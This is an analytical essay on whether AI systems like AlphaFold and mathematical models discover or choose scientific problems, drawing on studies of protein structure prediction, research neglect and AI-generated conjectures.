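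Callaway and Naddaf (2026) report in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* that Biohub used ESMFold2 to predict 1.1 billion structures. Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* holds over 260 million. But the computational biologist Martin Steinegger questioned how well ESMFold2 would predict the structures of proteins very different from those already known, because its predecessor had not been especially good at this.

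After AlphaFold's success, CASP's organizers changed the test. CASP (2026) describes the main aim of the 17th round, held in 2026, as breakthroughs in areas where deep learning has not yet produced them, such as antibodies, RNA and molecules that change shape. The organizers' call for proteins included the rule of thumb that a structure is probably too easy for CASP if AlphaFold 3 can model it well. A program could apply this rule by running AlphaFold 3 and checking the result. But the organizers also asked for problems whose solution would have practical importance, and AlphaFold 3 cannot assess practical importance.

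The results of the 2026 round came out at the end of November. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Mao and Yang (2026) write that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and antibody complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs side by side, then evaluates the candidate structures and selects the best.

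### Nature's answers to people's questions

AlphaFold learned from measurements recorded in the PDB, whereas the first AlphaGo learned from expert games, which recorded what people thought were good moves. If every biologist expected a protein to have one shape and an experiment showed another, AlphaFold would learn the shape from the experiment.

The rules of the game determine who has won, so every game AlphaZero played against itself gave it a reliable result to learn from, without opinions or measurements. AlphaFold cannot generate reliable answers in this way. Training on its own predictions gave it no new information about whether they were correct. Experimenters had to supply that information one protein at a time.

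Researchers chose some proteins because they mattered to medicine and others because they were easy to measure. Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, report that after decades of work, measured structures covered only 17 percent of the amino acids in human proteins. According to Jumper and colleagues, AlphaFold is trained to predict the shape of a protein that is most likely to appear in the PDB. The archive's selection of proteins and conditions is therefore a form of inherited salience, even though no human opinion decides where the atoms go.

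DeepMind partly corrected for this by grouping similar sequences and sampling each structure less often the larger its group, though resampling cannot supply structures that nobody has measured. If the archive had 50 structures from one popular family of enzymes and one from an obscure protein, training would use the whole family about as often as the single protein.

Some of the resulting gaps are large:

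- **RNA.** Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the most likely reason for the poor predictions is the shortage of examples. The PDB released only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024.
- **Disordered proteins.** A single set of coordinates cannot describe something that has no single shape. One task at CASP16 was to predict the range of positions taken up by a flexible link of six amino acids. None of the 35 submissions came close to matching both kinds of experimental data.
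- **Proteins with few known relatives.** AlphaFold 2's accuracy falls substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences. Some proteins have few relatives, but the number also depends on which organisms people have sequenced. When Jumper and colleagues removed two databases rich in sequences from environmental microbes, the average score at CASP14 fell by 6.1 points, and a few proteins lost more than 20.

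Membrane proteins, which sit in the fatty layer around cells, are hard to measure. CASP's organizers list them among the weaknesses of current methods, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that recent predictions were as accurate for membrane proteins as for others. The comparison used only 15 membrane structures or parts of structures from three contests, whereas the 2024 contest alone had 54 of all kinds. It is unclear whether the programs are weak at predicting membrane proteins, because people have tested them on so few.

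The claim that structure prediction is solved for single proteins also needs qualifying. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* found no incorrect overall folds, but *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* notes that this success is mainly for proteins with at least distant relatives of known structure, and advises caution with truly novel ones.

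### Why DeepMind chose proteins

Protein folding largely meets the three criteria for choosing problems that Hassabis set out in Hassabis and Manyika's conversation.

An average protein could fold into roughly 10³⁰⁰ shapes, so a program that tried them one by one would need longer than the age of the universe to finish.

AlphaFold also had enough data to learn from without a simulator. Hassabis said that the 150,000 or so known structures, which biologists had assembled over decades, were "just about enough".

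The last criterion is a clear objective. For a natural system, Hassabis gave the example of free energy, which a folding protein tends to reduce. DeepMind instead trained AlphaFold 2 mainly to minimize the distance between predicted and measured structures. This was possible only because people had already measured so many structures.

Among problems that meet these criteria, Hassabis prefers those that would have a huge impact if solved. He pictures knowledge as a tree and looks for "root node" problems, whose solutions open up new branches of research. He counted protein folding as one because it is important for understanding disease and finding drugs.

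Moult gave Randolph a more practical reason, saying that DeepMind saw folding as a good problem because the company could find out "in a clean way" whether it had succeeded. But a problem can be important without having a clean test. The behavior of disordered proteins, for example, is much harder to score but may matter a great deal in some diseases.

Hassabis's criteria therefore favor problems that other people have already worked on. A discovered problem, in Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi's sense, has no clear objective, because nobody yet knows what a good answer would look like, and it is unlikely to have decades of suitable data. The criteria are sensible for a company deciding where to apply its methods, but they would exclude many problems that nobody has noticed.

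All these choices came before AlphaFold's training began. People also decided when to move on to other work. Randolph reports that Google DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team by the summer of 2026. Moult was not surprised, and imagined the company asking what its next mission should be.

AlphaFold 2 outputs only a structure and estimates of accuracy. It could not request a measurement of one protein to improve its predictions for thousands of others, or report that a protein has no single structure and suggest studying how its shape varies. Either would have shown some ability to find problems, even without choosing its own field. A low confidence score can lead a biologist to a puzzling protein, but disorder, a shortage of related sequences or a missing partner molecule could each produce the same score. The program does not determine which explanation is right or whether the question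 is worth pursuing.

### Are the predictions discoveries?

In a recorded talk in June 2026, *AI Creativity and Discovery*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that generative AI can produce things that are novel or good, but not both at once. Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. He said the good parts of a generative system's output come from its training examples, and the novel parts come from randomness.

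Sutton argued that to make discoveries, a system has to produce variations, evaluate them and keep the best. Supervised learning has no evaluation step, he said, so it cannot make discoveries on its own.

Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist who works on language, objected by pointing to AlphaFold. It learned from known protein structures through supervised learning, yet it has predicted structures that nobody had seen and that experiments later confirmed.

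In his talk, Sutton listed AlphaFold among systems that have found things both novel and good. He said that these systems have additional features that make discovery possible, but he did not say what AlphaFold's are.

The best candidate for evaluation in AlphaFold is its confidence score. DeepMind trained five versions of the network and used the score to select the best prediction for each protein, so the program had variation, evaluation and retention. DeepMind also used confidence to select which of the network's own predictions to train it on. But the network learned to produce this score by supervised learning too. Either the score counts as evaluation, and supervised learning can provide the step that Sutton says it lacks, or it doesn't, and AlphaFold made accurate new predictions without that step.

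Sutton could reply that the researchers and the program made the discovery together, because DeepMind's researchers supplied the evaluation by trying many designs and keeping the ones that best predicted measured structures. This is a reasonable account of AlphaFold's development, and Sutton accepts that people can supply the evaluation. But developers of language models also test many designs and keep the best, so the reply would not distinguish AlphaFold from the systems he criticizes. AlphaFold 3 is even harder to distinguish from them, because it generates atomic positions by diffusion, a technique that many image generators use.

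Goldberg therefore seems to be right that supervised learning can produce new, correct results. It can when unfamiliar cases follow the same regularities as the training examples, as most proteins with known relatives appear to. Sutton's three steps matter more where those regularities are less helpful. At CASP16, for example, the most successful method for antibodies generated many candidate structures and refined them, and the winning system from Nankai and Tianjin also selects among candidates.

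Judging a predicted structure can be harder than producing one. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested general-purpose coding agents on predicting protein structures. The agents did reasonably well with access to databases of sequences and structures, and much worse without it. They did barely better than chance at choosing between their own attempts.

The dispute is about new means. Under Sutton's definition, a discoverer needs a goal by which to judge its variations, and he ended by urging people to share their goals with AI systems. Even if AlphaFold fully meets that definition, it discovered answers to a question that biologists had set.

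### Can an opaque prediction be knowledge?

Nobody has extracted a general law of protein folding from AlphaFold. Zakharova, in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, argues that this creates a trilemma, because the following claims are all plausible but cannot all be true:

1. AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge.
2. An untested prediction is scientific knowledge only if it follows from a theory, law or mechanism that is itself scientific knowledge.
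3. Scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque, which means that no human has it or has any way to get it.

To support the first claim, she observes that scientists treat AlphaFold's database as an authority. In drug discovery, they often design molecules using a predicted structure and don't run laboratory tests until much later.

Her argument for the second claim uses a lottery. I may know that only one ticket in a million wins, but I do not know that my ticket will lose. Similarly, a program's good track record does not seem to give us scientific knowledge of one particular structure. For the third claim, she imagines a black box that falls from the sky. It would be absurd to call its contents scientific knowledge if nobody could ever access them.

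Zakharova rejects the third claim. She draws on the philosopher Alexander Bird, who argues that scientific knowledge belongs to the scientific community and need not be in any individual's mind. On this view, the principles implicit in AlphaFold's network can count as knowledge because they function as knowledge in science, even if no person can state them.

The second claim may be easier to reject. Unlike the odds on lottery tickets, which are all the same, AlphaFold's confidence varies from protein to protein and even within a protein, and researchers have checked it against thousands of measured structures. Scientists trust many instruments on similar grounds. Predictions can even help to correct measurements. At CASP16, an assessor used a comparison with predicted structures to suggest possible improvements to three experimental ones. If a confident prediction can be knowledge because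 the method is reliable, we need not also say that science knows a law that nobody can state.

Opacity may hinder the search for problems more than it hinders knowledge. With a theory of folding, biologists would know which proteins ought to fold, and any exception would immediately raise a question. AlphaFold provides the structures without the theory, so somebody still has to look through them and notice what is strange.

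## Whether AlphaFold drew attention to neglected proteins

AlphaFold did not choose its own problem, but it may have changed which problems biologists work on. Before its release, biologists had almost completely ignored many proteins, partly because so little was known about them. A predicted structure gave them a starting point. If they then studied these proteins, AlphaFold helped correct a pattern of neglect that it could not recognize.

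### How unevenly biologists study genes

Many genes carry instructions for making proteins, so the number of papers on such a gene roughly measures interest in its protein. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018) combined data from 36 sources on these genes in humans. Five percent of the genes accounted for half of the publications, and 27 percent had never received a full publication.

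Some of this imbalance is reasonable, because some genes matter more than others. The most studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least studied to show signs of importance, such as a statistical link to a human trait, but they received 13 times as much attention.

To find out why, the researchers trained a model to predict the number of papers about each gene from 430 of its physical, chemical and biological features. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect match. Fifteen of the features, such as the length of the gene and the amount of its protein in a common type of laboratory cell, predicted the number of papers almost as well on their own. Scientists had already suspected that these features affect how easy a gene is to study with traditional methods.

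Scientists also tended to keep studying the same genes. The 16 percent of genes that they had reported on by 1991 still accounted for 49 percent of the literature in 2015. When the model also included the number of papers on related genes in other species, the correlation rose to 0.87. The model predicted how much the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) spent on each gene with a correlation of 0.70. Surprisingly, adding more than 3,000 features about links between genes and diseases raised this only to 0.73.

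More information would not necessarily have led researchers to study neglected proteins. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (2024) reports that these genes often turn up in large experiments, but that researchers drop them when they write up the results. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* (2020) reports that genome-wide experiments had identified genes that probably mattered for the disease, but that researchers continued to ignore those that had not been widely studied before. Stoeger and colleagues add that working on little-known genes can put young scientists' careers at risk.

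People had noticed this neglect well before AlphaFold. In 2014 the NIH started a program called Illuminating the Druggable Genome because drug research had concentrated on a small set of proteins. The program estimates that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 proteins, but approved drugs target only about 15 percent of them (Hill and Stein 2026, *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*).

### Predictions for famous and obscure proteins alike

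Measuring a single protein structure can cost $100,000 or more, so laboratories have to choose which proteins are worth the money. DeepMind hardly had to choose, because AlphaFold's predictions are so cheap. *Clustering predicted structures at the scale of the known protein universe* (Barrio-Hernandez, Yeo and colleagues, 2023) describes how the public database grew. The first release, in 2021, concentrated on humans and 20 other much-studied organisms. Later releases added a curated collection of well-documented proteins and organisms from the World Health Organization's priority lists. By 2022 the database had more than 200 million structures and covered nearly every known protein, apart from viral proteins, which DeepMind left out for safety reasons, and very long ones.

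Human priorities therefore determined the order of the predictions but had much less effect on the final coverage. DeepMind ran AlphaFold on obscure proteins from soil bacteria just as it did on hemoglobin, although the predictions might be less accurate for proteins with few known relatives. The company had removed the need to choose which proteins to predict, so the wide coverage did not come from AlphaFold choosing more wisely than people do. People still had to decide which of the 200 million structures to look at.

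### Searching the database for something new

Comparing every structure in the database with every other would have taken about ten years on a 64-core computer. Barrio-Hernandez and colleagues first grouped proteins with similar sequences, which left 52 million groups, and kept the most confident prediction from each. They then compared these structures using Foldseek, a program that translates a three-dimensional shape into a string of letters, which a computer can compare almost as it compares text. The comparison took five days. After they removed fragments and structures that resembled no other, 2.3 million clusters of similar structures remained.

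About 31 percent of the clusters matched no known structure or protein family, but these clusters were mostly small and contained only 4 percent of the proteins in the database. Biologists already knew something about most of the large families.

An unfamiliar structure may also be a prediction error. The researchers took the most confident predictions from the unexplored clusters and searched them for pockets where a small molecule could bind. About a third of the 1,770 pockets they found were implausibly large, and the researchers suspect that several of these structures are wrong.

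Durairaj, Waterhouse and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering new families and folds in the natural protein universe*, searched the same database for proteins of unknown function. They called a group of similar proteins "dark" if existing annotations covered no more than 5 percent of any member's length, and found that 34 percent of groups were dark. They then took the 6.1 million groups with very confident predictions and linked those with related sequences into a network.

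Durairaj and colleagues based one of their methods on another program's errors. The language model ProtNLM had generated names for uncharacterized proteins. In one family of 53 related proteins, several of the names had nothing to do with each other, so they were probably guesses. The researchers looked for dark families of more than 50 proteins with unusually varied names, and found 290 that were probably new to science. A program could run this search by itself, just as one could have searched for large swings in KataGo's predictions, but the researchers came up with the idea of using inconsistent names as a clue.

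The researchers followed up another dark family in the laboratory. Its genes usually sat beside a second gene, which in a few cases encoded a protein resembling a known antitoxin, a protein that bacteria use to neutralize a toxin of their own. The predicted structures suggested that the two proteins fit together. When the researchers put the genes into *E. coli*, the first protein stopped the bacteria from growing and the second restored their growth. They named the toxin TumE, after the Estonian word for "dark".

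### The β-flower

Durairaj and colleagues also searched the predicted structures for unusual shapes. They divided each structure into small overlapping pieces and assigned each piece to one of 1,024 local shapes. A detector they trained on measured structures then flagged 699,084 predicted structures whose combinations of local shapes were rare or absent among the measured ones.

Many of these were not new folds. Short ones were often fragments, probably the result of sequencing errors, and long ones tended to be repetitive. Other proteins looked strange because they take their proper shape only when attached to a partner, which the prediction had left out.

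One flagged protein was only 96 amino acids long and had no relatives in the network. Its chain forms a shallow barrel of ten short strands, with long loops on one side that look like petals, so the researchers named the shape the β-flower. A search by shape found similar proteins in 43 other groups, with eight, ten or twelve strands. The automated searches found no match among measured structures, but the researchers noticed that the twelve-strand version resembled part of a human protein called Tubby, with one strand in a different place in the sequence. Proteins like Tubby bind or move fatty molecules in cell membranes, so β-flowers might do something similar, though the researchers did not test this.

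AlphaFold predicted this protein's shape and gave the prediction a high confidence score. The researchers built the separate detector that flagged the shape as unusual, decided that rare shapes were worth pursuing, and picked it from nearly 700,000 candidates. They say they could explore only a few families in depth.

Human attention is still scarce in this work. *CATH v4.4* (2024), an update to a database that classifies protein shapes, reports 13,860 possible new folds among the predictions. Its curators had classified 479 of them, and even these remain hypothetical until experiments confirm them. Searches that link unknown proteins to known ones are easier to interpret. *Exploring the protein universe with distant similarity detection methods* (2025) describes one that connected 35 protein regions of unknown function to families of known function.

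### Measuring the effect on a whole field

These discoveries show that researchers could use AlphaFold to find neglected proteins, but not whether biologists in general changed what they studied. Researchers tried to measure this in three studies from 2026, each using a different comparison.

Hill and Stein compared proteins with and without a measured structure before AlphaFold. A prediction added little information about the first group but a great deal about the second, so a shift in research toward the second group would suggest that AlphaFold caused it. The study followed 546,646 proteins from 2017 to 2024 and counted papers about them on topics other than structure. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, looked for breaks in long-running trends in laboratory measurements and in other biomedical papers. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How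 AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, used laboratory measurements of 530,495 proteins to compare proteins that AlphaFold predicts confidently with those it does not.

| Study | What it measured | Change after AlphaFold |
|---|---|---|
| Hill and Stein | Papers on proteins without a measured structure, relative to proteins with one | Up 16 to 25% |
| Hill and Stein | Early drug tests on the same proteins | No significant change |
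| Sun and colleagues | Share of newly measured structures that are of novel proteins | 4.4 percentage points above the earlier trend |
| Sun and colleagues | Share of papers using structural knowledge that discuss understudied human genes | 3.2 percentage points above the earlier trend |
| Mohnen and Gans | Further structures of proteins that laboratories had already measured | Up 64% |
| Mohnen and Gans | First structures of other proteins | No increase |

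### A shift in the literature

Hill and Stein's first result is the strongest evidence that AlphaFold broadened research. Research on proteins with and without a measured structure had followed similar trends before 2021, but by 2024 research on those without one had increased by 35 to 40 percent relative to the others. Papers on proteins without a measured structure were also about 50 percent more likely to cite AlphaFold, though only about 2 percent of all the papers did.

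The result concerns growth rates, because the two groups started so far apart. Hill and Stein estimate a number κ for the extra growth in the second group, and the relative increase is

e^κ − 1

For one of their measures κ is 0.201, which gives 22 percent. Suppose the average protein with a measured structure has ten papers in some period and the average protein without one has one paper, which is roughly the imbalance they found. If the first figure grows by a tenth, to 11, the second grows by a tenth and then by a further 22 percent, to 1.34. The neglected protein has gained in relative terms, but the gap has widened from 9 papers to 9.66.

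A protein without a measured structure may still be well studied. Sun and colleagues came closer to measuring neglect by using earlier work by Stoeger and colleagues to identify 6,981 of 15,056 human genes as potentially understudied. The share of papers on these genes fell until 2021 and then leveled off. Sun and colleagues describe this as a 29 percent increase because they compare the share with what it would have been if the decline had continued. The estimate therefore depends on the assumption that the decline would have continued. They also warn that other things changed at the same time, including the return to laboratories after the pandemic.

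The lack of a clear effect on drug research suggests that not knowing a protein's structure was only one obstacle. Before chemists test thousands of molecules on a protein, they usually want evidence that it plays a part in a disease. Hill and Stein think biologists may now be gathering this evidence, since papers on disease are among the kinds that have increased. However, their estimate of the effect on drug research is imprecise, and drug companies leave many of their tests unpublished.

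### Disagreement about laboratory work

The evidence is less consistent on whether AlphaFold changed which proteins laboratories choose to measure. Sun and colleagues found that the share of novel proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year and stopped falling after AlphaFold's release. The change was concentrated among proteins with confident predictions and in papers that cite AlphaFold. Mohnen and Gans found that confident predictions led mainly to more work on proteins that laboratories had measured before. When laboratories measured a protein for the first time, it was more often close to a known one, and completely new folds became less common.

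Part of the disagreement may come from different definitions of novelty. Sun and colleagues count a protein as novel if nobody had already measured a protein whose sequence is at least 70 percent identical to it. A protein whose closest measured match is 60 percent identical would count as novel, but Mohnen and Gans would place it close to existing knowledge. Laboratories may therefore have moved to new proteins that were fairly similar to ones already measured. The studies' findings also differ on whether confident predictions encourage first measurements, which the definitions do not explain.

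Other evidence is inconclusive. Hill and Stein found that laboratories were measuring about as many structures as before, and that the average confidence of AlphaFold's predictions for the proteins they measured had hardly changed. But they mention a study by Qian, also from 2026, in which structural biologists moved away from proteins that AlphaFold predicts very well. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, studied AlphaFold's effects for the Innovation Growth Lab, which received support from Google DeepMind but kept control of the analysis. Google DeepMind (2025) reports their finding that researchers who used AlphaFold submitted over 40 percent more novel structures. However, researchers who already wanted to study unusual proteins had more reason to use AlphaFold, so AlphaFold may not have caused the difference.

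If Mohnen and Gans are right, the pattern could reinforce itself. Today's measurements become training data for future systems, and the structure of an unfamiliar protein may help those systems more than another structure of a familiar one. But the laboratory that measures it pays for the work and receives only some of the benefit. Each generation of programs would then inherit its emphasis from the experiments that people found convenient.

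### Does AI narrow science as a whole?

A much larger study found that AI was associated with narrower research. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) analyzed 41.3 million papers from across the natural sciences. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the main figures. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers and received 4.84 times as many citations. But with the use of AI, the range of topics scientists collectively studied shrank by 4.63 percent, and engagement between scientists fell by 22 percent.

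Hao and colleagues' explanation is that scientists who use AI move towards the areas with the most data. This can be a good choice for each scientist and still leave the field as a whole studying a narrower range of topics.

The figures are limited as evidence about neglect. Successful scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, so AI may not have caused the difference in papers and citations. The measure of breadth also doesn't show which topics disappeared, and a field could narrow because researchers abandoned dead ends or broaden because they took up trivial questions. An average over many tools and sciences can also hide a tool with the opposite effect. AlphaFold may be such a tool, since it supplied information about millions of proteins for which laboratories had produced hardly any.

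### The pull of problems that can be scored

Bisht and colleagues argue that AI affects which problems get studied even when people choose them. Machine learning needs a numerical objective, so projects that use it tend towards questions where success can be measured numerically. They compare this to the McNamara fallacy, in which an institution measures what is easy to measure, disregards the rest and eventually behaves as if the rest did not exist.

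Bisht and colleagues' main example is the search for solid materials to replace the liquid in batteries. A program can propose materials that conduct ions well, because conductivity is a clear target. But a useful battery material must also remain stable where it touches other parts, and factories must be able to produce it in bulk. Somebody has to judge which of these difficulties is holding the field back. Bisht and colleagues say that current systems take this judgment as given, and that researchers too often start from what a tool can do instead of what a field needs.

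This seems right about how such projects begin, and it fits DeepMind's criteria for choosing problems well. But Bisht and colleagues go too far when they cite Hao and colleagues' results as evidence that hard problems with little data "go untouched", since those results show a contraction of under 5 percent. People also preferred convenient problems long before they had AI, and Stoeger and colleagues found that the inequality of attention to human genes had stayed constant since 2000.

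The way laboratories responded to AlphaFold also complicates the argument. Mohnen and Gans point out that predicting a protein's basic fold is a well-defined computational problem, whereas working out how it moves and what it binds to is not. They found that laboratories responded to AlphaFold by measuring more proteins in alternative shapes and attached to other molecules, which meant more experimental work on the questions that are harder to score.

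### Easier to study, or wrongly neglected?

Sun and colleagues offer a simple model of how a prediction tool changes a researcher's choice. The researcher picks the project with the highest expected payoff, which is the chance of success times the value of the discovery, minus the cost. Projects differ in their distance z from existing knowledge. If h(z) is the chance of success, the tool's contribution is

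r(z) = h(z) with the tool / h(z) without it

The tool encourages exploration when r is larger for distant projects than for familiar ones, and draws people back to familiar projects when r is smaller for distant ones.

Suppose that a discovery about a familiar protein is worth 10, one about an unfamiliar protein is worth 30, and either project costs 2.

| Project | Chance of success before | Payoff before | Chance of success after | Payoff after |
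|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar protein | 80% | 6 | 88% | 6.8 |
| Unfamiliar protein | 10% | 1 | 30% | 7 |

Here r is 1.1 for the familiar protein and 3 for the unfamiliar one, so the researcher switches to the unfamiliar one. That protein was worth 30 all along, so the tool changed the researcher's choice without changing anyone's view of what matters.

Hill and Stein give the example of the biochemist Andrea Pauli, who had spent years trying to understand how sperm and egg fuse. Her laboratory had found a protein on zebrafish eggs that fertilization requires, but nobody knew what it bound to on sperm. AlphaFold's structure for Tmem81, a protein with no known role in reproduction, helped the team propose that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins together bind the egg protein. Experiments supported the idea. An obscure protein gained attention because it helped answer a question Pauli already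 had.

To judge that people have wrongly neglected something, one must compare the attention it receives with the attention it deserves. Stoeger and colleagues made this comparison when they listed little-studied genes with strong genetic evidence of importance and good prospects for experiments. A program could also compile such a list if somebody told it what counts as importance. It would have found a neglected problem for itself if it had been asked only to help reduce disease and had compared the evidence with the literature without being told to.

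C1orf106, a gene that Stoeger and colleagues discuss, would have been a good candidate for study. It had the second-strongest genetic association with ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, and turned up often in large experiments. Yet nobody followed it up until shortly before their study, when experiments showed that its protein helps control the junctions between cells. A predicted structure might have made those experiments easier to plan, but it contains no information about the disease or about how few people had studied the gene.

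## Tests of whether AI can pose or choose problems

In November 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann had posed in 1859. Earlier that year, in a conversation with Manyika, Hassabis had used the same conjecture as an example of something AI could not do. He was asking whether a system could come up with a conjecture as meaningful as Riemann's, not whether it could prove it, and he thought coming up with one was much more difficult than solving a hard problem.

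Nobody had to notice that the Riemann hypothesis mattered. It concerns the number of primes up to x, written π(x), and how far that number strays from a standard estimate, Li(x). In the version that Das (2026) gives in *Mapping Mathematical Hardness*, the hypothesis is true exactly when there is a constant C such that, for all large x,

|π(x) − Li(x)| ≤ C√x log x

David Hilbert put the Riemann hypothesis on his list of leading unsolved problems in 1900, and a century later the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a proof. People chose the problem, and an answer is right or wrong by the rules of logic. A proof by an AI system would therefore be a new means to an existing end.

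The disproof of the unit distance conjecture is a less simple case. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a three-by-three grid, with neighbors one unit apart, have 12 such pairs, and some other arrangements have more. Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n, staying below n^(1+ε) for any ε above zero once n is large enough. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, reports that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample in 2026, which mathematicians have since checked.

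People posed this problem too, but few had pursued the direction that settled it. A mathematician who believes a conjecture will usually try to prove it, and years spent looking for a counterexample that does not exist will produce little to publish. A program does not face that career risk. Deciding to look for a counterexample was a small piece of problem finding, because it changed the question from why the conjecture is true to where it fails. But anyone who asks whether a conjecture is true has already raised both possibilities, so the model did not have to produce a new question.

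In *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a report for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, 张 (2026) writes that the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan called the disproof real conceptual progress. He said the model had introduced some small new abstractions and had not simply searched by brute force. The model still combined ideas already in the mathematical literature.

Researchers have good ways to test whether AI can solve research problems in mathematics. In June 2026, in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues gave four AI systems ten unpublished problems from mathematicians' own research. Expert referees passed at least one solution to seven of the problems, and one solution impressed them with a new approach. The team wrote that finding interesting conjectures and the right definitions is at least as important as proving theorems, but they had no concrete proposals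 for an experiment to measure whether AI could find them.

The lack of such a measure soon became a practical difficulty. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) recounts that mathematicians were still examining a 166-page result on the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about fluid flow, when hundreds more AI-generated manuscripts appeared. When there are more results than people can read, someone has to choose which ones deserve attention.

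### Programs that propose conjectures

Douglas Lenat's program AM, from 1976, was an early attempt to make a computer explore mathematics without a fixed problem. It started with about a hundred elementary concepts, such as sets, and a few hundred rules of thumb written by Lenat. Some rules suggested tasks, such as finding examples of a concept, and others estimated how interesting each task was. AM always worked on the task with the highest estimate. It arrived at prime numbers and at Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians already knew both, and Lenat's rules determined what AM treated as interesting.

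Graffiti, a program Siemion Fajtlowicz developed in the 1980s, produced new conjectures that mathematicians went on to study. The conjectures were inequalities between numerical properties of graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. A later version kept an inequality only if no graph in its collection violated it and if it gave a tighter bound for at least one graph than every inequality Graffiti already had. For example, if a property has the value 5 for one graph and the best existing upper bound is 8, a conjecture that gives 6 meets the second condition. One that gives 9 would have to improve the bound for some other graph. The rule removes redundant conjectures but does not test whether the property is worth studying.

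Language models have made conjectures much easier to produce. Das describes a project in which several models generated 792 conjectures about soluble groups, a class of algebraic objects. About 420 were distinct, and only 40 of those survived a computer search for counterexamples. A system called LeanConjecturer generated over 12,000 conjectures, of which about 3,700 were valid and too hard for a standard automatic prover.

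Das judges such conjectures by the Birch test, which the mathematician Bryan Birch proposed as a counterpart to the Turing test. To pass, a discovery must come from AI without human intervention, uncover a concrete mathematical structure and be important enough to start new research. Das applied the test to the HypothesiX system, which uses GPT-5 and generated 78 conjectures about primes. The system was prompted for a simple but non-trivial inequality between the number of primes and the number of twin primes (primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13).

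HypothesiX responded by defining a function that was new to the literature. When you divide a large pair of twin primes by a number Q, the two remainders are also two apart, apart from wrapping round at Q. For each such pair of remainders that twin primes can have, r and r + 2, the function counts the primes up to x with each remainder and keeps the smaller count. It then adds up the results:

B(x) = Σ min(π(x; Q, r), π(x; Q, r + 2))

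HypothesiX produced the conjecture that the number of twin prime pairs up to x is never more than B(x) + 2, for any x ≥ 7 and any Q that is a multiple of 6 with no repeated prime factor. Das checked this for Q = 30 and Q = 210 and found no exceptions up to a million, but it fails for Q = 330 and x = 13. There are three twin prime pairs up to 13 (3 and 5, 5 and 7, 11 and 13), while B(13) is 0, so the conjecture allows only two. Das proved a weaker version for every Q, but it follows almost directly from the definition of twin primes, since each large pair adds one prime to each of two matching counts.

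HypothesiX chose a new quantity to study, which goes beyond solving a stated problem. But Das supplied the topic and the kind of result wanted, and it is doubtful that the conjecture meets Birch's third condition. Das also proposes scoring non-triviality automatically by a conjecture's distance from a cluster of known ones. People selected those known conjectures, so the score would also depend on inherited salience.

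### What makes a theorem interesting

In a November 2026 study, Gangloff tried to measure interestingness more systematically by inferring what mathematicians find interesting from the results they single out. The main data came from Mathlib, a library of computer-checked mathematics whose contributors list 3,205 theorems as main results. Gangloff also used 1,684 named theorems, such as Fermat's little theorem, and four curated lists of theorems.

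For each theorem x, Gangloff measured features such as the length of the statement, the length of the proof and the depth of the chain of earlier results behind it. The estimated interest of the theorem to a group of people c is a weighted sum of these features:

I(c, x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + wₖφₖ(x)

Each φ is a feature, and the weights w best fit the group's own choices. The table shows how often a score ranked a theorem people singled out higher than an ordinary one from the same subfield (guessing would give 0.5).

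| Basis of the score | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of proof relative to statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| How much later theorems use the result | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| All features known once the theorem has a proof | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| A language model's rating of the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Those features and the rating together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

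No single feature did as well as the combination. The three groups also largely agreed. With one shared set of weights in place of its own, the score for main results fell only from 0.783 to 0.758. The share of the signal that remained was therefore

(0.758 − 0.5) / (0.783 − 0.5) = 0.91

The figures for the other two groups were 98 and 99 percent. The shared weights favor results whose proofs are long compared with their statements, build on many earlier results and draw on several subfields. Individual mathematicians' tastes also differ in stable ways, but these differences are small compared with what they share.

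This is good evidence that a program can learn to recognize the kind of theorem mathematicians value. It is weaker evidence that a program could pose good problems, because many of the useful features come from the proof, and a new conjecture has no proof. In a separate test on 20,144 research papers, simple features of the statement scored 0.529, barely better than guessing, but a language model scored 0.669.

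Gangloff also had a language model write dull variants of good theorems, such as needless special cases. After clues were removed from the surrounding text, using the score to pick out the real theorem worked only 33 percent of the time, against 21 percent by chance. New definitions were harder still to judge. A definition's later use was a better predictor of whether mathematicians singled it out than anything visible in the definition itself.

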